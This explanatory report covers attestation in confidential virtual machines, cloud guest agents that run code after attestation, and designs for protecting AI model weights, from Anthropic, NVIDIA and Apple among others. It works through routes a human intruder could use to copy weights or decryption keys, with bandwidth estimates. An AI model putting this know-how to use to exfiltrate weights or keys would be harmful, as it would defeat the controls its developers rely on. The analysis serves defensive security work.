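| AL0 | Nothing | Everything that could be wrong with an ordinary virtual machine |
| AL1 | The processor is genuine, up to date and protecting the machine | Any software could be running |
| AL2 | The firmware | The kernel or the program that loads it |
| AL3 | The kernel, its settings and the small temporary disk it starts from | The main disk |
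| AL4 | The main disk, with the operating system and applications | Anything that changes after the checks |

Attestation that stops at AL2 checks the processor and firmware but not the operating system. An attacker who has replaced the operating system can therefore request a genuine report that contains the attacker's own public key. The processor and firmware pass the check, so the verifier opens a connection to the attacker and sends the tenant's secrets, which the attacker can receive on a machine with no memory encryption. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that the tenant is then basically no safer than without attestation.

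To reach AL3, machines often use a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in many computers. It records measurements that later programs can't erase. It can also hold the disk's decryption key and release it only if the boot software is unchanged.

AL4 matters because the host supplies the disk. Storage attacks are a large enough problem that *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (Kuznetsov, 2026) covers them separately. A common defence is dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks every block of a read-only disk against a tree of hashes. The top hash depends on all the others, so if the tenant puts it in the kernel's settings, the AL3 measurements cover the whole disk.

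### An extension that arrives after attestation

Suppose a tenant builds a read-only image that contains Azure's Linux agent, calculates the expected measurements and starts a confidential VM from the image. The machine passes attestation at AL4 because its measurements match, including those that cover the agent's files. The tenant's key service then gives the machine the key to an encrypted data disk.

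Suppose someone with access to the control plane adds an extension. The agent detects the change, downloads the package to a writable area and runs it as root. The extension can then read the decrypted data and send it elsewhere.

The report from 9:00 is still accurate. The processor is genuine, and the firmware, kernel, system disk and agent are the ones the tenant approved. But the report doesn't cover the extension, which wasn't on the machine at the time. If the verifier requests another report at 10:05, the measurements will be the same, because none of the measured software has changed.

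Restarting the machine may not reveal the extension either. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that a machine's measurements reflect its initial boot state, so later changes appear only after a restart and only if they persist. AWS recommends a read-only file system that keeps temporary changes in memory, where a restart erases them. This is good practice because each restart returns the machine to a known state, but in the example, the restart would also erase the extension, and the machine would pass attestation again.

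AL4 can therefore show that the agent is the expected program, but not what it has done since. Scopelliti and colleagues didn't test software such as cloud-init or Azure's agent, but they warn that either could defeat a confidential VM's protection if its operation were compromised. They suggest checking cloud-init's configuration before it runs and disabling software the machine doesn't need.

### What run-time measurement would add

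Linux can continue measuring after the machine has started. Its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) records a hash of each program as the kernel loads it, and the virtual TPM protects the record from tampering. In the example, IMA would record an unfamiliar hash for the extension's program at 10:00, and the verifier could detect it at 10:05.

By then the extension would have had access to the data for five minutes. IMA's record therefore can't prevent the damage, but it can help limit it, for instance if the machine has to pass a new check before it receives each further secret. IMA also doesn't measure every component, and an attacker can sometimes change a file between its measurement and its use. Scripts are a particular problem, because some IMA configurations record the program that runs a script but not the script itself.

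Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025), in *Full Trust Alchemist*, built a more flexible system. It adds small programs to the Linux kernel at the points where the kernel decides whether to allow an action. These programs can block actions and record events relevant to a particular verifier. The system checks each configuration request against certificates that the owner installed in advance. The machine can therefore reject settings that didn't come from someone the owner authorised, which is close to what Kuznetsov found missing.

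The prototype runs on AMD's SEV-SNP, and Galanou and colleagues report that it slows the machine only slightly. But the prototype needs a launch measurement that covers the kernel and its temporary disk as well as the firmware. The large clouds' AMD machines generally didn't offer that measurement in early 2025, so the system was easier to use on a company's own servers.

### What a signed allow list would add

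An allow list like Azure Arc's could stop the extension before it runs. If the tenant put the list on the measured disk, the attestation report would cover both the list and the agent. The agent could also check signatures to reject altered or forged packages.

Microsoft has added policies and signature checks to Azure's Linux agent that provide most of this. Version 2.14.0.1 of the agent could already block extensions that a policy disallowed, according to SUSE's *Recommended update for python-azure-agent* (2025).

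A hostile host might be able to bypass the signature checks by slowing them down. Microsoft's spring 2026 release notes, *Azure/WALinuxAgent pre-v2.15.2.0*, mention a change that turned off signature validation if it took too long, and the host decides how much processor time a guest gets. However, the change dates from when the feature was still in development, and it may not apply where a policy requires a signature.

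More basically, a signature shows who published a package, not whether the tenant wants it. The tenant still has to leave the Custom Script extension off the list of permitted extensions, even though it is a legitimate Microsoft package. A dishonest operator could also sign a harmful new version of a permitted extension. To prevent that, the tenant would have to approve exact versions or sign the packages with their own key.

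### How the clouds compared in 2024 and 2025

All of this assumes the tenant can trust the measurements. Scopelliti and colleagues tested AMD-based confidential VMs on the three large clouds in March 2024. All three could reach AL4 if the tenant trusted the operator's software and statements. Without that trust, AWS reached AL2, Google Cloud AL1 and Azure AL0.

A year later, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) examined more products in greater detail in *SoK*. They found that every major operator kept control of part of the software that tenants had to trust.

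| Product | What the tenant could verify | What the tenant had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Azure confidential VM (AMD) | The operating system, but only by trusting Azure's own software | Closed-source firmware and paravisor, a layer beneath the operating system |
| Azure confidential containers (AMD) | Which containers and commands the tenant had permitted | The closed-source operating system and guest agent that enforce those limits |
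| AWS confidential VM (AMD) | The firmware, which is open source | The disk image, which a closed-source AWS tool modifies before launch |
| Google Cloud confidential VM (AMD) | That the processor is genuine and answers new requests | Closed-source firmware |
| Google Cloud confidential VM (Intel) | The boot software, but only by trusting Google's firmware | Closed-source firmware, which also takes the later measurements |

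AWS did best on firmware. Tenants can build it from the published source code and check that the result matches the measurement in the processor's report. To verify anything loaded after the firmware, they need AWS's virtual TPM, which runs outside the confidential VM, so they have to trust the hypervisor.

Azure did worst in the 2024 test because its machines couldn't request a new report from the processor. They provided a report from startup, which couldn't include a random number from the verifier, so a tenant couldn't tell a current report from an old one without trusting Azure.

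Eisoldt and colleagues apply a strict standard, under which a tenant should have to trust only the processor maker. A tenant who trusts the operator but worries about other tenants or a flaw in the hypervisor still gets better protection from products that fall short of this standard than from an ordinary machine. The researchers also acknowledge that companies pooling sensitive data often worry more about each other than about the cloud.

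One possible reason operators keep control is that tenants may lack the skills or resources to supply their own firmware. Another is that governments can press operators to provide access to data. The US CLOUD Act, for example, can compel companies to hand over data stored abroad.

### Azure's paravisor

The paravisor is operator-supplied software that remains in an Azure confidential VM after the tenant removes the guest agent. Microsoft created it so that tenants could use mostly unmodified operating systems, which weren't designed for a hostile host. It emulates hardware devices inside the protected machine, provides the virtual TPM and checks signals from the hypervisor before passing them on. At startup it also requests the attestation report and sends it to an attestation service, and the machine doesn't boot if attestation fails.

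The paravisor has more power than the guest's root user. AMD's design divides a confidential VM into four privilege levels. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the paravisor runs at level 0, the highest, and the guest's operating system runs at level 2. On Intel processors, the guest's operating system runs in a second virtual machine nested inside the paravisor's. In both cases the operating system has to trust the paravisor, which the tenant can't uninstall from inside the machine.

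Microsoft's hypervisor can also run confidential VMs without a paravisor if the operating system handles everything itself. Perezvargas wrote in 2023 that Azure supported this too. Whoever creates the machine has to choose the mode at that point, because the mode can't change later.

Tenants have a reason to remove Microsoft's agent even if they still have to trust Microsoft's paravisor. The processor measures the paravisor at launch, so if Microsoft changed it, the measurement should change too. Tenants might not know what the new value meant, but they could refuse to release their keys until they found out. The agent, however, can receive a new instruction at any time without affecting the measurements. Also, none of the paravisor functions that Microsoft describes involves running scripts from the control plane.

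### What has changed since the comparison

Azure has since become more open. Its Intel-based confidential VMs became generally available in February 2026, initially in two US regions. They are Azure's first confidential machines to use OpenHCL, an open-source paravisor, according to *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs* (simranparkhe, 2026). Outsiders can now look for flaws or hidden functions in the code. But a tenant can be sure that a machine runs that code only if they can build it themselves and get the same measurement that the processor reports.

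AWS has made it easier to verify the rest of the machine. In September 2025, it introduced instance attestation, which also covers machines with GPUs (AWS, 2025). The tenant builds an image and receives a reference measurement of its entire contents. AWS's key service can then block a machine from using a key unless its measurements match the reference.

Instance attestation uses AWS's virtual TPM, which Eisoldt and colleagues had rejected because it runs outside the confidential VM. AWS also runs the key service. The feature therefore protects well against a tenant's own administrators and against intruders, but it can't prove anything to a tenant who distrusts AWS.

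These improvements don't meet the strict standard of the 2025 comparison. In October 2025, ANSSI still considered it impossible to attest every step of a confidential VM's startup on existing clouds. Tenants could do it on physical servers they controlled, but this required expert engineering.

Many tenants don't use the available checks. A year after ANSSI's paper, the talk *Running mutable OS images on Confidential VMs* (Kuznetsov and Singh, 2026) discussed companies that simply move an ordinary operating system to a confidential VM and expect it to be safer. The abstract, published by the Linux conference All Systems Go! (2026), says this looks like "security theater" in many cases. The speakers have added features to systemd, the program that starts most Linux systems, to block some attacks on machines that use public cloud images.

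### Building an image without the agent

Microsoft's *Harden a Linux image to remove Azure guest agent* gives a procedure for tenants who don't want its agent in a confidential VM. The tenant opens an Ubuntu image as a disk on another machine and uninstalls the agent's package from the image. Tenants who don't plan to reinstall the agent also delete its stored data, settings and logs.

The tenant then has to replace one of the agent's functions, which is to tell Azure that a new machine is ready. Without this message, Azure may treat the deployment as failed even if the machine works. Microsoft supplies a short script that sends the message, and the tenant copies the script into the image and sets it to run at startup. The tenant can then create confidential VMs from the image.

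These machines can't use anything that depends on extensions, including Run Command, Azure's monitoring tools and password resets through VMAccess. Manual scaling still works, but automatic scaling, in which Azure adds or removes machines as demand changes, is more limited. This is presumably because some scaling rules depend on measurements that an extension collects inside the guest.

Microsoft's steps don't remove cloud-init, which Ubuntu images normally also contain. A tenant who follows only those steps may still have a program running as root that applies settings from the host. To meet Kuznetsov's objection, they also have to disable cloud-init or restrict what it accepts, and put the necessary settings in the image.

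AWS goes further in its *Sample Amazon Linux 2023 image description*, an example for machines that even the tenant's own administrators can't enter. The image leaves out the SSM Agent and EC2 Instance Connect and disables the serial console. AWS also recommends a firewall inside the machine and immutable file systems. The image is meant for instance attestation and doesn't require a confidential VM, but the same choices make sense on one.

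Removing the agent makes maintenance less flexible. The tenant builds a new image, records its measurements and replaces the old machines instead of patching them while they run. This works well for large groups of identical servers, which many companies already manage this way. It is much less practical for a single server that administrators have adjusted by hand over years. If a machine fails, the tenant may have to replace it without finding out what went wrong.

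Tenants also need attestation to confirm that the agent is absent. The host supplies the disk, so it could start the machine from a different image that contains an agent. Tenants should therefore withhold all secrets from the machine until its measurements match the image they built.

### When a restricted agent is acceptable

Some tenants may prefer to keep the agent but remove its ability to run code. Microsoft publishes the source code of Azure's Linux agent, so a tenant can inspect the program and include it in a measured image. The tenant can also turn off extensions in the agent's configuration file, which disables run commands too. This can be a reasonable compromise, but only under several conditions.

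Automatic updates could replace the agent after attestation, and the tenant would no longer be running the program they inspected. The planned check on the agent's own signature wouldn't prevent this, because it would only confirm that Microsoft had released the new version. The tenant therefore has to turn off automatic updates and put new versions of the agent into new images.

Besides turning off extensions, the tenant has to turn off provisioning, because the agent can use it to set up accounts and login keys. The configuration file distributed by DragonFly BSD has a separate setting for this, which can be set to "disabled". The tenant should also stop the agent from uploading diagnostic logs to the host. All these settings have to be on the measured disk, where the host can't change them unnoticed.

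Even then, the agent exchanges messages with the host, so its code has to handle hostile input safely. Linux developers have spent years preparing the kernel's drivers for this. The guest agents were written when everyone assumed the host was trustworthy, and DigitalOcean's agent is an example of how a mistake in handling metadata can give the host root access. A tenant who keeps an agent should check it for this kind of flaw in particular, or pay someone to.

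An agent can be designed to restrict the operator, as in Azure's confidential containers. The tenant writes a policy that lists the permitted containers, commands and settings, and the processor includes a hash of the policy in its attestation report. The guest agent checks that the policy it receives matches the hash and blocks anything the policy doesn't allow. If the operator substitutes a different policy, the tenant can see the change in the report. But in the 2025 comparison, the agent and the operating system around it were closed source, so tenants couldn't confirm that the agent enforced the policy.

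A restricted agent is most useful to a tenant who needs one or two specific extensions, such as a backup tool, and can approve exact versions of them. The tenant also has to consider that a backup or monitoring tool may copy confidential information to the operator's own services. If the tenant needs no extensions, a fully restricted agent does little more than report that the machine is ready. Microsoft's replacement script does the same job with much less code to inspect.

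## What the path means for GPU machines holding model weights

AI developers train and run large models on rented multi-GPU machines, often using hundreds or thousands of them together. These machines usually start from the same kinds of disk image as other virtual machines and contain the same guest agents. But an intruder with root access to one of them may be able to copy a valuable model, and more people tend to have root access to these machines than to an ordinary server.

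### Agents on GPU images and clusters

AWS publishes machine-learning images with NVIDIA drivers installed. AWS's *Deep Learning Base OSS Nvidia Driver GPU AMI (Ubuntu 24.04) 20260814* (2026) describes an image for several types of GPU machine, including AWS's P5 and P6 lines. The image includes version 3.3.4793.0 of the SSM Agent, which lacks the fix for the port-forwarding flaw, although AWS had released that fix a month before the image. A tenant who used the image without updating the agent probably still had the flaw. An older image, described in AWS's *Deep Learning Base AMI with Single CUDA (Ubuntu 22.04) 20260307* (2026), includes version 3.3.3050.0, which predates the fixes for both the port-forwarding flaw and the file-download flaw.

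On most AWS machines, the agent stays inactive until the tenant authorises it. SageMaker HyperPod, AWS's managed service for GPU clusters, needs an active agent because users log in through it. AWS's *SSH Into Your HyperPod Cluster* explains that HyperPod doesn't expose SSH ports to the internet, so users connect through Session Manager. Since February 2026, they have also been able to open a session directly from the AWS console, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports node actions from the console* (2026).

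AWS's instructions are inconsistent about which account such a session uses. In *Accessing your SageMaker HyperPod cluster nodes*, the user starts as root and switches to an ordinary account before running jobs. *Mapping cluster users to IAM principals for access* says sessions start by default as ssm-user, the shared account that Session Manager creates. The difference matters little for security if ssm-user keeps its usual administrator rights.

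According to AWS, researchers, software engineers, data scientists and administrators typically share a HyperPod cluster. They may open a root session at the start of each working day, whereas root sessions on a web server are mostly for emergencies. Tenants can link each person's cloud identity to a separate Linux account, so that the machine records each person's activity separately.

On Azure and Google Cloud, GPU machines started from the standard images also run the usual guest agent from the first boot.

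Many companies run models on Kubernetes, where every machine has another agent called the kubelet. It takes instructions from the cluster's control plane and starts containers, usually with root privileges. Someone with broad permissions in the cluster may therefore be able to start a container that controls the whole GPU machine, or run a command in the container that holds the weights, both without the cloud's run command. A tenant who removes the guest agent still has to restrict these permissions. On a managed service, the cloud operator usually runs the cluster's control plane too.

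Some tenants rent bare-metal servers, which are whole physical machines. These run without the operator's hypervisor, which removes the operator's easiest way to read memory from outside. But the operator still owns the hardware and usually keeps access to a management controller, a small separate computer on the server's circuit board. The controller can typically restart the server, change its firmware or open a console even when the operating system is off, so the tenant has to trust it too. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* includes an instruction to check the controller's firmware version on one Dell server. The operator's standard image for a bare-metal server may also contain an agent.

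### Copying the weights or copying the key

The output of a run command is far too small to carry a large model. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 TB. Azure's original run command returns at most 4,096 bytes, so copying the model through command output would take about 244 million runs. Each run takes at least 20 seconds, and a machine can run only one at a time, so the copy would take about 155 years and leave 244 million entries in the activity log.

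AWS's limit of 24,000 characters of output per command doesn't help an intruder much. Output has to be text, and four characters of text typically carry three bytes of data, so each command could return about 18,000 bytes. Copying out the whole model would still take more than 55 million commands.

A decryption key, however, is usually 32 bytes long, or 64 characters in hexadecimal, so a single run command could return it with plenty of room left. The thief would also need the encrypted weights, but the machine has to load them from somewhere, often a storage bucket that its cloud role can read. Code running as root on the machine can use the role's credentials to download the encrypted weights, or to request the key from the key service if the role has permission.

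The other main danger is the machine's own network connection. A script that can reach a server on the internet can send the weights there instead of returning them in its output. How long this takes depends on how much outbound traffic the tenant allows.

| Route out of the machine | Rate | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Azure's original run command | 4,096 bytes every 20 seconds | 155 years |
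| Network limited to 1 megabit a second | 125,000 bytes a second | 93 days |
| Network limited to 100 megabits a second | 12.5 million bytes a second | 22 hours |
| Network at 10 gigabits a second | 1.25 billion bytes a second | 13 minutes |

A tenant can set a low limit on outgoing data for machines that only answer users' questions, because text takes up little space. Suppose a machine sends each of 1,000 users 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. At four bytes per token, that is 400,000 bytes a second. With the limit set at that rate, a thief who used all of it would need 29 days to copy the model, and users would notice that the service had stopped working.

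A thief who controls 100 machines with the same model can get around a limit on each machine by sending a different hundredth of the weights from each, which completes the copy in about seven hours. The tenant therefore also needs a limit on the cluster's total traffic, and preferably a list of permitted destinations. NVIDIA allows outbound connections only to a few necessary services, such as the one that releases keys.

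These limits don't stop a thief from taking a key, which is small enough to fit in almost any permitted message. To protect keys, the tenant has to control which machines and people can obtain them and what those machines can run. An agent that accepts arbitrary scripts makes both kinds of theft easier, but removing it helps little if the tenant leaves the network and the key service open.

No public report describes anyone stealing model weights through a guest agent or a run command. Intruders known to have used these commands mostly wanted passwords and company data. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that weights are safe from this path, since a victim might not notice the theft or might not disclose it. A thief who could read an unencrypted copy in a storage bucket also wouldn't need a run command.

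### How a GPU keeps weights from the host

A confidential VM encrypts the main memory, but a GPU has its own memory. The weights have to move from main memory to the GPU before the model can run, so the GPU needs protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to provide it.

The better method uses a GPU with its own confidential-computing features, such as NVIDIA's H100. The confidential VM and the GPU encrypt the data that passes between them, so the host can't read it. The GPU decrypts the weights and keeps them in private memory. It turns off debugging tools and performance counters, which could reveal what it is calculating.

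In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's description, the weights are unencrypted inside the GPU, and the hardware protects them by blocking everyone else's access to that memory. The GPU therefore doesn't have to decrypt a value each time it reads one, a step that Jain and colleagues had warned would be prohibitively slow. This protection is often called GPU memory encryption, which is slightly misleading.

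The other method is for chips without these features. The processor or hypervisor gives the confidential VM sole access to the chip, but data travels unencrypted between the two. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this method isn't fully secure. If the hypervisor enforces the restriction, the tenant also has to trust the operator, which a confidential VM is supposed to make unnecessary.

More AI chips are gaining their own protection. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026 that Google had introduced the first confidential version of its TPU, the AI chip it designs itself. Google pairs it with AMD server processors.

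The protection has practical drawbacks. NVIDIA warns in its operations guide that some features of CUDA, its programming system for GPUs, don't work in this mode, so programs that rely on them need changes. With some versions of the host software, the host also needs twice as much memory as its virtual machines can use. In the configuration NVIDIA tested, tenants couldn't divide one GPU among several virtual machines.

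None of this protects the weights from code running as root in the guest, which can usually read the memory of the program that sends the weights to the GPU. NVIDIA's documentation for FLARE, its software for training models across several organisations, warns that a confidential VM alone isn't enough to protect a model. Companies also have to control access to the machine, its network and its storage.

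### Releasing the key to an approved machine

Attested key release lets a developer store encrypted weights almost anywhere and decide which machines can read them. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process for a model that runs on someone else's hardware.

The developer builds and signs the machine's image, encrypts the weights, and gives a key service the key and the rules for releasing it. The operator then starts a confidential VM from the image, and the VM goes through attestation, which includes reports from both the processor and the GPU.

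The verifier rejects the machine if the firmware or software is unexpected or if the GPU's protection is off. If everything matches, the key service sends the key over a secure channel. In the version Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the service encrypts the key with a temporary public key from the attestation report, so only that machine can read it.

Developers often encrypt the weights with one key and encrypt that key with a second. The second key can stay in the key service permanently, which makes it much harder to steal, but the machine still receives the first key.

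The location of the key service determines who can bypass these checks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options.

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud operator's own key service | Easiest to set up, and often supports attestation already | The operator or an intruder with an administrator's account can change the release rules |
| A machine the developer controls | People who control the cloud account can't change the rules | The developer has to build the service securely and check attestation reports correctly |
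| Inside the confidential VM that runs the model | The key never leaves protected memory | Difficult to build, partly because the machine may have no safe place to store keys permanently |

In their example of the first weakness, an intruder takes over a developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the key that protects them, and edits the key's policy to give themselves access. The attack doesn't involve a guest agent or a GPU machine. A developer who uses the operator's key service should therefore restrict permission to edit key policies at least as strictly as permission to run commands.

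The developer also has to withdraw approval from old images. If somebody discovers a flaw in an approved image and its measurements stay on the list, an attacker can start a machine from that image, receive the key and use the flaw to get the weights. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. They also recommend logging every use of the key.

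Attested key release checks the machine before the key arrives but, like other attestation, can't control what an agent runs there later. A developer who relies on it therefore has to make sure that nothing in the image accepts new code from outside, or that it accepts only approved code.

### Anthropic's small trusted loader

*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which accompanied Anthropic's June 2025 paper with Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes a design that separates the code that handles weights from everything else. Most of the software that answers users' requests runs on an ordinary server, which Anthropic treats as untrusted. A small program called the loader runs in a separate virtual machine, where it decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip.

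The loader appears to the server as an AI chip that accepts programs and returns encrypted results. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code after several engineers have reviewed it. Engineers can therefore change the untrusted server often without approving a new loader each time.

This separation also suggests that engineers could keep a guest agent on the untrusted server for repairs and leave it out of the loader's machine. An intruder who used a run command on the untrusted server would find encrypted data and could send requests to the loader, but couldn't read the weights.

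The design still depends on the operator. Anthropic said that the features for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips weren't yet well established, so it would rely on its compute suppliers for the security of their data centres and hypervisors. It also described the work as early research, and it's unclear from the post how much of the design Anthropic uses today. Among other additions, it was considering a limit on outbound traffic from servers with decrypted weights, which would slow the kind of copying in the 1 TB example.

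### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA considers a different situation, where a developer delivers its model to a customer who runs the hardware. The customer wants to keep its data private, and the developer doesn't want the customer's administrators to copy the weights. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the people who operate the hardware control when the machine starts and whether it is available, but can't read the weights or keys.

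The developer builds the guest's image. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* lists what the image should contain: essentially the software that runs the model, checks attestation and reports on the machine's health, and "nothing else". SSH and interactive login are off. The list includes no guest agent that could install extensions or run scripts from the control plane.

If someone changes a measured part of the image, such as the kernel or the program that runs the model, the image's measurements change and the key service withholds the key until somebody approves the new version. These checks may miss code that arrives later, so the design depends on the developer leaving anything that could load such code out of the image. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* makes the developer responsible for securing the image.

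For Kubernetes, NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* recommends running each group of containers in its own small confidential VM. The kubelet stays on the host, outside that VM, so the cluster's administrators can start and stop the containers but shouldn't be able to read their memory.

The AI developer Cohere uses a similar arrangement for its Model Vault Encrypted service. Cohere's *Security Model* treats the cloud provider, the Kubernetes control plane and Cohere's own staff as untrusted. While running, the service checks containers against an open-source policy, so it can load new ones without accepting arbitrary containers. Cohere acknowledges that some firmware from hardware makers and the cloud platform is closed source, and that hardware attacks remain possible. The service mainly protects customers' questions and the model's answers, not Cohere's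 weights.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has gone furthest in removing administrators' access. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024, answers requests too demanding for the AI models on a customer's phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the servers have no remote shell or interactive debugging tools. They also have no general logging system, and only measurements and log entries that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the machine.

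All code on a PCC server must be on a list that Apple signs for that server. A security chip loads the list, and nobody can change it while the server is running. Apple says the system must not let anyone expand administrators' access by loading more software, which rules out anything like Azure's extensions or AWS's run commands. Apple also publishes the software, and a customer's phone sends data only to servers that can prove they run a published version.

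Apple designed these rules to protect customers' data, including from its own staff. They also protect model weights, because nobody can open a shell and copy them, but Apple doesn't make the same promises about the weights.

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run PCC on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the rules stay the same and phones will trust only software Apple has approved. The servers use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA's GPU protection and Google's Titan security chip. Components that could leak customers' data need approval from at least two security chips made by different companies, so a flaw in one should not be enough to fake an attestation. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system.

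In addition to using a confidential VM, Apple requires the host's software to meet its rules for transparency and restricted access. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google developed open-source host software for this purpose. Most tenants would find this hard to copy, because few are important enough for an operator to change its host software for them. Apple said it would introduce the full set of protections gradually over the summer, so the first machines may have had fewer.

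| Design | Code that can load after start-up | Who signs or approves it | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's loader | Programs for the AI chip | Anthropic's build server, after review by several engineers | Weights and users' data |
| NVIDIA's confidential VM | No separate route for new code, if the developer leaves all agents out | The developer signs the image and approves its measurements | Weights and the customer's data |
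| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Containers that the policy permits | Cohere's public build process and container policy | Users' data |
| Apple's PCC on its own servers | Only code on the server's fixed list | Apple | Users' data |
| Apple's PCC on Google Cloud | Only software that meets Apple's rules | Apple | Users' data |

### The flaw in Apple's start-up code

A machine without a shell still has to be set up. PCC has a program that does some of the work cloud-init does on an ordinary cloud machine. It runs as root when a server starts, reads the configuration and installs the rest of the software. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in this program that let an attacker write files to the server as root.

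The program did not check the names of files inside the packages it unpacked, so a misleading name could place a file outside the intended folder. The function that should have checked the configuration was empty, and the check on a package's contents was optional. In a test version of PCC that Apple provides to researchers, Sentry's researcher used the flaw to send a server's performance data to a computer he controlled. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery.

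The attacker had to control the server's configuration, so the flaw didn't let strangers on the internet into PCC. But it supports Kuznetsov's warning about provisioning agents, since a hostile operator might well control that configuration. The flaw also shows a benefit of Apple's openness, because the researcher could examine the source code and run the software himself. On most clouds, outsiders can't test the operator's part of the system this way.

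### RAND's security levels

The best-known standard for protecting weights is the set of five security levels that the US research institute RAND defined in a 2024 report. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the top two levels, SL4 and SL5, are for models with dangerous capabilities. These levels are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading state-backed groups to the most capable nation-states.

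For both levels, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing once it is available. The hardware should resist physical attacks, and the protected machine should create the key that encrypts the weights and keep it inside. Developers should also decide in advance which code can run there, then audit and sign it.

An ordinary guest agent can't meet that last condition, because its purpose is to run code nobody chose in advance. A restricted agent might, if it accepted only packages the developer had audited and signed. The condition on keys rules out relying on an operator's normal key service, since the operator could release the key on its own.

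Developers need to do even more to reach SL5. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND recommends a team of experts to look for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights. The team would presumably have to examine any agent left in the image, which is another reason to leave the agent out. For the most dangerous models, the developer may also want to prevent its own staff from reading the weights, starting when training begins.

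Apple proposed a separate scale for cloud AI in June 2026. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) describes its four levels. At level 0, customers must trust the company's policies. Level 1 requires an isolated environment that outsiders can audit, and level 2 lets users verify the software and stops operators from targeting particular people. Level 3 adds protection against sophisticated hardware attacks and minimises trust in the cloud provider. RAND's levels remain the more useful guide for weights, because Apple's scale concerns users' data and Apple's own product reaches the top level.

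### The dispute over insiders at compute suppliers

Critics have questioned whether Anthropic's security commitments cover a senior insider at one of the companies it rents computers from. They argue that such a person could have someone open a server, tamper with the hardware and copy the weights while they are in use. Ordinary cloud data centres aren't built to resist the people who run them, and the critics point out that Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs describes protections that suppliers don't yet fully provide.

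Others reply that the weights can still be protected without technical guarantees. A developer can run the model in a restricted environment, release keys only when needed and check that its supplier guards against dishonest staff. The largest cloud companies also run classified systems for the US government, so they have experience with insider threats. The critics answer that commercial models mostly run in ordinary data centres, not classified ones.

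Much of the disagreement is about what a commitment to protect weights means. If it means that no supplier could steal them, the critics have the better argument. Anthropic said it relied on suppliers for physical and hypervisor security, and processor makers don't promise that their chips will withstand attacks by someone with physical access. If a developer may count the supplier's own controls, the answer depends on whether those controls are good enough, and outsiders have little evidence either way. Anthropic's arrangements may also have changed since 2025.

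Guest agents are a small part of this dispute, because an executive who can send people into the data centre doesn't need one. Removing the agent helps only against employees who can use the command service but can't physically reach the servers.

### What is harder without an agent

Debugging is the most obvious loss. AWS says HyperPod operators often need to connect to a machine to find out what went wrong, restart machines that stop responding and replace failing ones. HyperPod replaces many unhealthy machines automatically, but a person still has to handle some problems.

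Without a login, engineers have to decide in advance what the machine will report. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* suggests collecting information such as response times, GPU use and application errors, but no user data, weights or keys. This is enough for many common faults. If a rare fault requires a measurement nobody thought to include, engineers have to reproduce the fault on a test machine without the real weights.

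Urgent patches also take longer. With an agent, an administrator can send a security update to every machine within minutes. In NVIDIA's design, the developer has to build and approve a new image, restart the machines, and reload the weights on each one. A service with spare machines can do this in stages, and a developer that practises often can make it reasonably fast. The delay is most dangerous when attackers are already using a flaw.

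Emergency access is possible without weakening these rules, but only if it is limited. NVIDIA lets the operator restart or replace a machine in an emergency, but not log in to it or obtain its keys.

Replacing a broken GPU should be easier than diagnosing it. The operator can move the work to another machine through the control plane, and the new machine goes through attestation like any other. It may still fail attestation if its GPU has newer firmware than the developer approved, so the developer has to keep the list of approved versions up to date.

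Training a model is much harder to do this way than using it to answer questions. A training job can involve thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, and one failure can hold up all of them, so engineers want to get into a faulty machine quickly. Researchers also change the code often, and having several people review and sign every change would slow them considerably.

The published designs don't solve this. NVIDIA's *Scope* excludes training and the management of large fleets of virtual machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also limit their paper to running finished models and don't cover the security of fast connections between GPUs. They suggest either training in protected machines from the start, or securing ordinary training servers as well as possible and destroying the unencrypted weights once an encrypted copy is ready.

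Most developers will probably have to keep guest agents on their training clusters for now. They can still limit who may open root sessions and which outside addresses the machines can reach. They can also keep the weights of finished models off those clusters, so that a researcher's stolen account doesn't expose every model the company has made.
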